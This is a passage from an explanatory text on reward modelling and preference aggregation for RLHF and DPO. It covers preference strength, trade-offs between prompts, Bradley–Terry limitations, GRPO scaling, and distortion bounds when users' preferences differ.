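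## Strength of preference and trade-offs between prompts

The writer of a rubric can deduct more points for a dangerous dose than for a missing rhyme. An ordinary comparison can't express that difference, because it records only which output won. Such feedback is *ordinal*, meaning that it ranks outputs. *Cardinal* feedback also measures how far apart they are, so a gap of 10 counts twice as much as a gap of 5.

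The distance between scores can matter even for a single prompt, because a policy assigns probabilities to responses. Suppose one policy always gives the evasive dose answer, M2, while another gives the correct answer, M1, 90% of the time and the dangerous answer, M3, 10% of the time. Even if everyone ranks the answers M1, M2, M3, which policy is better depends on their scores. If the scores are 1, 0 and −1, the second policy is better, averaging 0.8 against 0. If M3 should score −20 instead, the second policy averages −1.1 and the first is better.

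Training on several prompts can improve the output for one at the expense of another, because the same network produces both. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it began. They conclude that training makes trade-offs between prompts without any data on which prompts matter more. Noisy labels could also explain many of these increases, since a model that learns what most people prefer gets worse at predicting the minority's choices.

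### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a developer wants from ordinal comparisons alone. Suppose training can reach only two models:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine dose | M1 (correct) | M2 (evasive) |
| Birthday poem | P3 (forgettable) | P1 (warm) |

A pharmacy chain and a greeting-card company are each choosing a model. Both prefer M1 to M2 and P1 to P3. The pharmacy cares far more about the dose, so it wants model A. The card company is happy to send medical questions to a pharmacist, so it wants model B.

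However many times the two developers compare outputs for the same prompt, they agree on every pair, so they produce identical datasets. An algorithm given the same data and the same two candidates must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model. This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it applies to both RLHF and DPO.

The proof depends on a trade-off between prompts. If training could reach a third model that gave both M1 and P1, both developers would want it, and the order of preference would be enough. The proof also requires the algorithm to succeed for every possible developer. In practice, the pharmacy could declare that medical prompts count a hundred times as much, or put more of them in the training collection, since the RLHF objective averages over prompts. The theorem rules out only deriving such weights from the comparisons.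 One weight per prompt would not be enough, because the step from M3 to M2 may matter far more than the step from M2 to M1.

Whitfill and Slocum also work out what information would be enough. If a developer's preferences between models satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory, some reward r represents them, and the developer prefers whichever model has the higher expected reward, summed over prompts. (The axioms exclude interactions between prompts, such as wanting two answers to agree with each other.) Another reward r′ represents the same preferences if and only if

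r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

Same-prompt comparisons don't determine the constants b(x), but this doesn't matter here. The scale factor a, however, must be the same for every prompt. The developer therefore needs the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, measured on a scale that all prompts share.

### Do choices carry no strength at all?

The proof treats each developer's answers as perfectly consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers vary, and the reward gap between two responses can be calculated from how often annotators choose each one. If the pharmacy's annotators chose M1 over M2 95% of the time and P1 over P3 73% of the time, the gaps would be about 3 and 1. For the card company's annotators, the two percentages might be swapped. Enough repeated comparisons would then distinguish the two developers.

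People seem to choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. In the small memory study described earlier, participants repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones. If all pairs with the same label were equally hard to judge, these rates would imply reward gaps of about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better" under the Bradley–Terry model.

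Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose one text over another can be a very poor measure of how much the difference matters. People may prefer a text to a copy with an obvious spelling mistake nearly every time, and may prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice just as often. The Bradley–Terry model then assigns both pairs the same large reward gap.

Sun and colleagues state an assumption that explains why this happens: each annotator perceives the true gap plus a personal bias, and these biases have the same spread for every pair. How often annotators choose one option over the other then measures the gap relative to that spread. When two copies of a poem differ by one spelling mistake, personal taste hardly matters, so even a tiny gap decides nearly every choice.

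The error can also go in the opposite direction, with a larger reward gap for a trivial mistake than for a dangerous one. Suppose 40% of annotators don't know the safe limit for ibuprofen and choose the confident M3 over M1, while 99% reject the poem with the spelling slip. The fitted gaps are 0.4 for the dose and 4.6 for the spelling. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the exact solution would produce the spelling slip 1% of the time and the dangerous dose 40% of the time.

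Most real pairs have only one comparison, so a reward model has to pool similar pairs. Even then, it learns how often people notice a difference and agree on it.

Whitfill and Slocum's third objection is weaker. They asked people to put a value on improvements and found that the values, pooled over many pairs, did not follow the bell-shaped logistic curve that they say the Bradley–Terry model implies. But the model assumes that curve only for the noise in judgments of a given pair. It doesn't restrict how the true gap in value varies from one pair to another, so the pooled values are weak evidence about that assumption.

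### What a ranking across prompts would add

A full ranking of all prompt-output pairs would contain more information than separate rankings for each prompt, and would sometimes show which prompt has the larger gap between its outputs.

| Order from best to worst | Larger gap: M1 to M3, or P1 to P3? |
|---|---|
| M1, P1, P3, M3 | M1 to M3 |
| M1, P1, M3, P3 | Could be either |
| M1, M3, P1, P3 | Could be either |

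In the first row, the poems lie between the two dose answers. The distance from M3 to M1 includes the whole distance from P3 to P1 and a bit more at each end, so the dose gap must be larger. In the second row, either gap could be larger. Scores of 10, 9, 8 and 0 fit the order and make the dose gap 2 and the poem gap 9, but scores of 10, 2, 1 and 0 also fit and make the dose gap 9 and the poem gap 2. Two outputs for one prompt and two for another can interleave in six ways, and one pair encloses the other in only two of them.

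So even a reward model that met Sun and colleagues' standard, the correct order of all prompt-output pairs, could weigh the two prompts wrongly.

A deeper problem with the first row is that it assumes the level of a dose answer can be compared with the level of a poem, but preferences between models don't determine levels. Adding 50 points to every poem changes the order to P1, P3, M1, M3 but leaves the preferences between models unchanged, because b(x) can take any value. Someone who ranks M1 above P1 must therefore be answering some other question, such as which output is better of its kind. A ranking by that standard could put one poem first and the other last, even though the dose matters more.

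A developer could avoid levels by asking people to rank improvements instead of outputs. For example, if a model writes M2 and P3, people could say whether they would rather have it fix the dose answer or the poem. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such rankings can, under reasonable assumptions, determine utilities up to a linear transformation. The pharmacy and the card company would answer differently, a difference that did not appear in their ordinary comparisons.

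Levels are still useful for other purposes. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to compare outputs from two different prompts, one that had won its same-prompt comparison and one that had lost. Annotators preferred the loser 19% of the time and called a tie 28% of the time. Training on such judgments improved summaries of Reddit posts. With the same total number of comparisons, a model trained half on cross-prompt pairs beat the reference summaries 71.9% of the time, about four percentage points more often than one trained with DPO only on same-prompt pairs. In this experiment, ChatGPT both labeled the training pairs and judged the summaries, and every prompt asked for the same kind of text.

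Levels also matter when a developer filters a dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the best 30% of outputs from a pool covering 378 prompts. The selected outputs had average human helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. They then subtracted from each reward score the average score of other outputs for the same prompt. This preserved the order within every prompt, but the outputs selected with the new scores had average ratings 0.07 to 0.33 points lower.

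Three of those six models had learned from pairwise preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the overall level of their rewards for each prompt, yet these levels contained useful information, presumably because features that mark a good answer to one prompt often mark a good answer to another. Training the levels directly worked better still. Among small models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained, those that learned each prompt's average rating selected outputs rated 0.10 to 0.12 points higher than those that did not, despite being slightly less accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt.

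*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on signs of user satisfaction in real conversations, so that its scores are comparable across prompts. In the *Poolwise* test, it selected outputs rated 3.24, no better than the other six. A helpfulness level also doesn't measure what is at stake, so a perfect poem and a perfect answer about a dose would both get a 4.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

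To measure how much each choice mattered, Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers judge more than 25,000 pairs of outputs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's public data. For each pair, the labelers picked the better output and entered their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get it instead of the other. For part of the data, they stated this value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. One labeler valued an explanation of common data structures at 6.34 more than an output that read only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error. A more formal answer about the term "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13 more than a chatty one. The labelers reported that entering an amount made each judgment about 6% to 10% slower.

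Money has two advantages over a five-point scale. An improvement worth $5 is worth five times as much as one worth $1, whereas nobody supposes that a rating of 5 is five times as good as a rating of 1. And a dollar is the same dollar for a poem as for a dose. The reward model learns to match each gap to the stated payment w by minimizing

( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w )²

Whitfill and Slocum also adapted DPO to this loss. They proved that if the payments equal the true gaps and cover every pair, maximizing the learned reward selects the developer's preferred model.

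Their clearest experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which whole model they preferred. Ordinary DPO then amounts to counting which model wins more of the three prompts, while the payment version adds up the payments. Across 401 cases, the payment version selected the preferred model 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the payment version was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (Either choice counted as right if the labeler was indifferent.)

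This is good evidence that stated payments contain information about trade-offs. It probably overstates the benefit, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the labelers and supplied exact gaps, which no labeler can do. With strength measured without error, the payment version earned about 50% more reward than ordinary DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000.

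The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Choices that turned on substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Choices that turned on style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

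Claude 3.7 Sonnet sorted the choices into substance and style. As the theory predicts, the payment version gets about as many choices right, but it gets more of the valuable ones right and does worse on style.

These results are not very reliable. An accuracy of 51% is close to guessing, so neither model had learned much about these preferences. With a weaker KL penalty, the payment version rose to 65.0% and ordinary DPO stayed at 50.0%. With a stronger penalty, both fell to 34.0%, worse than guessing. The paper gives no margins of error for these results.

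The payments were also hypothetical, and someone putting a price on a correct answer about ibuprofen has to guess what it is worth to a stranger. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and real payments are not hugely different, but that research did not concern chatbot answers. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, labelers agreed about 67% of the time, which is typical for text comparisons. Payments from different people also need a common scale before they can be pooled, and five people are too few to show how well that would work on a dataset of commercial size.

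### Grades and other signals of strength

Graded comparisons are an easier source of preference strength, since many developers already collect them. In the training loss, the developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin from the reward gap, up to 3 points for the strongest grade, so that the model had to separate pairs with stronger grades further. Lambert reports that they dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. *HelpSteer2-Preference* instead multiplied the loss by the grade, from 1 to 3, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept that method. Other developers treat the grade as a probability. A label of 95% for the strongest grade sets a target gap of 2.9, and 65% for the weakest sets a target of 0.6.

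When a model scores the better output 3 points higher and the annotator gave the strongest grade, the ordinary loss is 0.05, the multiplied loss is 0.15, and the margin loss is 0.69, which is the ordinary loss for a model that scores both outputs equally. *HelpSteer2-Preference* warns that such a high loss can push a model away from predictions it has already got right. It also mentions that annotation errors are more common among slight preferences, which the multiplied loss counts least. A gain in accuracy from the multiplied loss may therefore come from giving bad labels less weight rather than from learning how strong the preferences are.

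Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that all these numbers are guesses, and their method learns cut-off points from the data instead. A reward gap that falls between the first and second cut-offs predicts "slightly better", one between the second and third predicts "better", and so on. The version that uses the same cut-offs whichever response is preferred had the highest average score in seven of twelve combinations of benchmark, dataset and base model, so it is a reasonable default but not clearly the best.

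It was better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out comparisons with seven possible grades, it was within one grade 72.5% of the time. The researchers also fitted cut-offs to already trained reward models, and the best of these models was within one grade 48.7% of the time.

But a grade doesn't measure how much an improvement on one prompt matters compared with an improvement on another. An annotator may call P1 much better than P3 and M1 much better than M3 because they judge each pair by what they expect of a poem or a dose answer. A method that reproduces both grades perfectly gives the two improvements similar reward gaps.

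Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, infers strength from signals that annotators leave behind. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, for instance. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's judgments, and uses only their order. Suppose an annotator made one choice quickly and another slowly, and the reward model currently gives them gaps of s₁ and s₂. Training raises the probability

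e^s₁ / ( e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1 ) × e^s₂ / ( e^s₂ + 1 )

This loss applies the Plackett–Luce formula to comparisons instead of outputs, with a dummy item fixed at zero and ranked last. Minimizing it pushes the model to make both gaps positive and the first larger than the second. With only one comparison in the group, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on a dataset in which four people had judged each pair. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the ordinary loss, and matched the ordinary loss's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength, slight or clear, gained 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to give reasons for their choices. They did not use the resulting reward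 models to train language models.

The best of these signals requires four judgments per pair. It also brings back the problem with choice frequencies, since four annotators may all agree about a spelling mistake but split over a dose. Response time could be misleading for a similar reason, because anyone can spot the spelling mistake at a glance, while a careful annotator will stop to look up the dose.

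### Keeping the scale during training

Even a reward model with perfect gaps is not enough if the training algorithm discards them. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, samples several outputs for a prompt and adjusts each one's probability according to

( score − average score for the prompt ) / standard deviation of the scores for the prompt

Subtracting the average harmlessly removes the constant b(x). Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the dose answers score 5, 0 and −5 and the poems 0.5, 0 and −0.5, both sets become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The algorithm then favors a slightly better poem as strongly as a correct dose. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this division reweights the prompts, so the training step generally no longer follows the original objective.

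*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both output quality and variety when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. Its explanation is that when the scores for a prompt are close together, most of the difference is noise, and dividing by their small spread magnifies it.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) instead discarded the scores' sizes and kept only their order. For each prompt, the best output gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values in between. This also beat GRPO at most stages of training, according to AI judges. Choi and colleagues argue that reward models are good at ordering outputs but bad at measuring how much better one is than another, so even a small difference in score is worth amplifying.

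The two explanations conflict, and which one is right may depend on how noisy the reward model is. GOPO does, however, discard all the information about stakes that could guide trade-offs between prompts. The usual evaluation, win rate, would not reveal this loss because it counts a better poem and a corrected dose as one win each.

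## One reward from many people who each answer a few questions

A pharmacy chain can decide how much an answer about a dose matters compared with a poem, but a public chatbot serves people who want different things. Its developer usually pools their comparisons and trains the reward model without information about who made each one, so the model has to give each output a single score for everyone. A common standard for that score is *average utility*, which is how good the output is for each person, averaged over the population.

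*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though this helps the majority only a little and the students who need the grant lose a lot.

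### Two populations with the same data

Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. Utility runs from 0 to 1, and each person chooses A with probability σ(5 × gap), where the gap is A's utility for that person minus B's.

| Group | Share of users | Preference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 70% | A by 0.3 | 82% |
| Low-income students | 30% | B by 1 | 0.7% |

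A wins 57% of comparisons, but B has the higher average utility, by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09.

In a different population, everyone prefers A by 0.06. Each person then chooses A with probability σ(0.3), which is also 57%. If each person answers once, both populations give the developer a list of independent answers, 57% of them for A. Asking more people only makes the estimate of that percentage more precise. Training toward A is right only for the united population, and no method can determine from these answers which population produced them.

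The information disappears because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If the low-income students' loss were 10 instead of 1, A's share of wins would fall only from 57.4% to 57.2%. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use a similar 70–30 split to show that the harm to the minority can grow without limit while the fitted reward still favors the majority's choice. They also prove that, when the features of the compared outputs differ by normally distributed amounts, the pooled fit is an average of people's preferences, weighted by the variance of each person's choices. People with stronger preferences get less weight because their choices vary less. The variance is 0.15 for someone who chooses A 82% of the time and 0.007 for someone who almost always chooses B.

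### Ranking by share of wins

With more than two outputs, the pooled fit ranks them by their share of wins, as in the earlier examples with three outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds however much people disagree, assuming unlimited comparisons and a score for each output that can be set independently of the others. An output's average chance of beating the others is called its *Borda count*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

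According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the Borda count favors outputs that are broadly acceptable over outputs with strong supporters and strong opponents. Critics of the rule say that this rewards blandness. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate it with three equally common types of reader, who give summaries these utilities:

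| Summary | Likes long summaries | Likes short summaries | Slightly prefers medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Its lead is small, since it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others when the choice probability is σ(gap). RLHF with a moderate KL penalty would therefore barely favor it, but with no penalty, the policy that maximizes the reward would always write the medium summary.

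The Borda count also depends on which outputs the developer compares. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two outputs appear equally often in the data and a third appears rarely. Raising the third output's share from 2% to 4% reverses the Borda order of the other two, even with unlimited data, while their average utilities stay the same. The researchers looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as outputs and estimating utilities from people's answers. Changing how often each option was compared could alter the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%. The reversals evidently don't require carefully chosen numbers, although survey options differ from chatbot outputs.

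Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted reward then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority. In the grant example, A still wins, and this method also discards the fact that the vote was close.

### How much average utility a method can lose

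Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio called *distortion*:

distortion = highest average utility any permitted policy could reach / average utility of the policy the method produces

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had. In the grant example, suppose high-income students get a utility of 0.3 from A and 0 from B, while low-income students get 0 from A and 1 from B. The average utility is 0.21 for A and 0.30 for B, so a policy that always writes A has a distortion of 0.30/0.21, or about 1.43.

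A method's overall distortion is its worst case over all populations, with unlimited data. It depends on how decisively people choose. Let γ be the multiplier in σ(γ × gap), which was 5 in the grant example. (The papers call it β, which already stands for the KL penalty here.) Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

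This is 1.08 for γ = 1, 2.5 for γ = 5 and 5.0 for γ = 10. The bound gets worse as people become more decisive, because people who always choose their favorite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof uses an example in which one output is much better on average than the others, but comparisons can't identify it. Suppose γ = 5 and about 20% of people give this output a utility of 1 and every other output 0. The remaining 80% give it 0 and every other output 0.1. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so every output wins half of its comparisons against every other, even though the best output has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08. A method can therefore only guess which output is best, and with many outputs it will almost always guess wrong. Making the weak preferences weaker raises the ratio between the two averages to the limit of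 2.5.

Nash learning from human feedback, described earlier, achieves this limit exactly. Its policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. A policy with a much lower average utility could do this only if many people weakly preferred it. For γ = 5, a weak preference shifts a person's choice probability by up to 1.25 per unit of utility, while a full-strength preference shifts it by only 0.49. The highest average utility can therefore be at most 2.5 times the Nash policy's, which is the ratio of these two numbers.

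The guarantees for RLHF are weaker. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | No limit on how far the policy moves | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about γ and γ²/4 | Can grow exponentially with γ |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about γ/2 | At least about γ/2 |

The entries are approximations for large γ. For γ = 5, the exact upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is 6.4. The bound in the last row still applies to RLHF and Nash learning even if each person makes several comparisons, because neither method takes into account which answers came from the same person.

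The exponential loss arises when most comparisons in the data are against an output the policy can't produce. With γ = 5, suppose 97% of people give outputs X, Y and Z utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% give them 0, 1 and 0. Z has the highest average utility, but the policy can't produce it. Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z, mostly because of the 3% who prefer Y, and X wins 3.2%. If the dataset compares X and Y with Z 150 times as often as with each other, the reward model scores Y above X, although X would win 71% of comparisons with Y.

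This does no harm if the policy can switch to Z. But if the reference model almost never writes Z, a tight KL limit leaves a choice between X and Y, and RLHF moves to Y. Average utility is then about 0.03, whereas X would have given 0.19. As γ grows, a smaller minority is enough to cause the error. Nash learning avoids this error by comparing X and Y mainly with each other. If the developer draws the two outputs in each pair in a correlated way rather than independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

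In the grant example, Nash learning also chooses A, which wins 57% of the time, so it doesn't solve the problem of pooled data. Its advantage is a better worst-case guarantee.

### What the worst cases leave out

A worst case shows what can happen in some population, but not how often. Gölz and colleagues suggest γ ≈ 4.6, which would mean that a person chooses the worst possible output over the best one in 1% of comparisons. They call the resulting guarantee of 2.34 for Nash learning quite reasonable. They leave open how badly RLHF does when the compared outputs come from the reference model itself.

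Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, for a version of RLHF that limits the size of the rewards. The exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the outputs in the comparison data and those the reference model produces. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly as γ · B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference model. When the two distributions match, RLHF's distortion is of order γ, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

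Ordinary RLHF can come close to this favorable case if most of the compared outputs come from the model before reinforcement learning, as they did for InstructGPT. The mismatch could be much larger in a dataset of outputs from other companies' models, which is another reason for developers to collect comparisons of their own model's outputs.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured average utility with held-out ratings. With γ = 4, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.27 in whichever of six groups fared worst. Its guarantee at that γ is 2.07 and covers only the population as a whole. On ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model produced while playing different personas, the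 figure was 1.32. The study didn't test ordinary RLHF.

These losses are modest, but it is easy to do well on the coffee test. Even serving the four coffees at random had a distortion of only 1.12 in the worst group, lower than Nash learning's.

Distortion also depends on how good the outputs are overall. If the high-income students in the grant example gave A a utility of 1 and B 0.7, instead of 0.3 and 0, the probability of each choice would not change and the low-income students would lose just as much, but the distortion would fall from 1.43 to 1.13. A distortion near 1 can therefore mean either that a method respects people's preferences or that most people find all the options acceptable.

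Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and assume unlimited comparisons, so their theory also leaves out losses from the errors a reward model makes when it scores outputs nobody compared.

### Asking the same person again

If the developer asks each student about A and B twice, the two populations no longer look alike. A student's two answers match 79% of the time in the divided population and 51% of the time in the united one. This assumes that students don't repeat an answer just because they remember giving it. Doing so would make their preferences look stronger than they are.

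Two answers per person are not always enough to determine which option people prefer on average. If p is a person's chance of choosing A, then d answers per person let us estimate the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The person's utility gap is ln( p/(1 − p) ) / γ, which no weighted sum of finitely many powers of p equals exactly. Two populations can therefore have the same averages up to p^d and still have opposite average preferences, though only if the average gap is small enough.

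Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate that ranking options whose average utilities differ by at least Δ takes on the order of log(1/Δ) repeated comparisons of the same pair by the same person on the same task. No method can use fewer, up to a constant factor. Making Δ ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of repeats.

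The obvious method does much worse. It estimates each person's gap from their answers, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages the estimates over people. This limit biases the average, because an estimate for someone whose true gap is 1 can be too low but never too high. Averaging over more people doesn't remove the bias, so the method needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. A gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many repeats.

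One of the better methods uses harmonic numbers, H_w = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w. If a person chooses A in w of d comparisons, it estimates the gap as

( H_w − H_(d−w) ) / γ

and then averages over people. With γ = 5, three choices of A out of four give an estimate of 0.17, and four out of four give 0.42. The estimate stays finite even when a person always gives the same answer, and its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

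"On the order of log(1/Δ)" can still mean many questions, because the constant depends on γ. In the grant example, even with unlimited students, the harmonic method puts A first unless each student gives at least 21 answers. The low-income students choose B so consistently that a short series of answers can't show how strong their preference is.

Aiyer and Shao's randomized method requires fewer questions per person on average. It draws a random number of questions for each person, usually small and occasionally large, and gives extra weight to the later answers to make up for their rarity. The average number of questions per person and task stays constant however small Δ is. In one set of simulations, it ranged from 1 to 2.24. A few people must still answer many questions, and the number of people needed grows as 1/Δ².

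Existing data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Users write their own prompts, so even these votes will rarely repeat a comparison. Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all its votes, as RLHF does. Gölz and colleagues warn that its top-ranked language model may therefore be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which affects any ranking based on share of wins. Gölz and colleagues don't show that the actual ranking is wrong.

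### Cheaper information about disagreement

Developers can estimate how much people's preferences vary without asking anyone the same question many times. Shirali and colleagues link pairs of answers that came from the same person and train a network to predict both together. They use its predictions to estimate this variation for each pair of outputs and correct the DPO loss accordingly. The correction is only approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the policy from a compromise that no group liked much toward the outputs with the highest average utility.

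A developer who knows what types of people there are can do better. Suppose high-income and low-income students were equally common and one of each judged every pair. The odds of choosing A over B are 4.5 to 1 for a high-income student and 1 to 148 for a low-income student. When the two students agree, the odds that they both chose A are the product of these odds, 1 to 33. The logarithm of this product is 5 times the sum of the two utility gaps, so the developer can work out the average utility gap from the unanimous verdicts alone.

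Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types of user who preferred different lengths. Reward models trained only on unanimous verdicts agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. This method discards every split verdict, and they prove that any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must do the same when there are more than three types. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores makes use of the split verdicts, but takes more computing and storage.

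Single anonymous answers are enough if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Aouad and colleagues show that the majority then prefers whichever output has the higher average utility, so their method fits the majority's choice on each pair instead of the exact win rates. In a test with simulated personas based on real people, and without assuming symmetry, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8% of pairs. It would fail in the grant example, which is far from symmetric because many people weakly prefer one side and a few strongly prefer the other.

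Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect disagreement rather than resolve it. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. For example, people judged some comparisons in Anthropic's public data by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied.

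Their reward model gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. When they trained it on the helpfulness data alone, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined, so the model's scores revealed the conflict even though the training data didn't label it.

The researchers also tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. A version that scored each output by the low end of its predicted range did so 13% of the time, and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66% against 68%). This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the method assumes a particular form for the distribution of scores and the researchers don't claim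 that it recovers average utility.

### Is average utility the right goal?

One could defend A in the grant example because it won the vote, and a rule that lets 30% of people override the other 70% because they feel more strongly needs a justification. Aouad and colleagues appeal to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum of individual utilities from axioms about rational choice. Shirali and colleagues make the more technical argument that a rule such as "help whoever is worst off" would depend on each person's level of utility, which comparisons don't reveal. A weighted average doesn't have this problem, and they consider equal weights the natural choice.

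Averaging still requires everyone's utility to be on the same scale, and these models set that scale by assuming that γ is the same for everyone. A person who chooses more consistently then counts as having stronger preferences. But people can also be consistent because they read carefully or know the subject, and a careless reader's preferences may be just as strong. Even unlimited repeated answers would not separate strength of preference from care or knowledge.

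Siththaranjan and colleagues think average utility would serve the low-income students better, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and mention that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right target. Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility necessary but not sufficient, since it can hide unfair treatment of particular groups.

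In the coffee study, for example, compared with serving coffees at random, methods that served everyone the same mix raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues' own method gives different mixes to different groups, which may overlap. It reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.27 to 1.09 at γ = 4.

A chatbot that knows a student's income could likewise explain the Pell Grant only to those who might qualify, without giving anyone else a worse answer. Personalization works for grants and poems, but Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, the safe dose of ibuprofen doesn't depend on which answer the user prefers.
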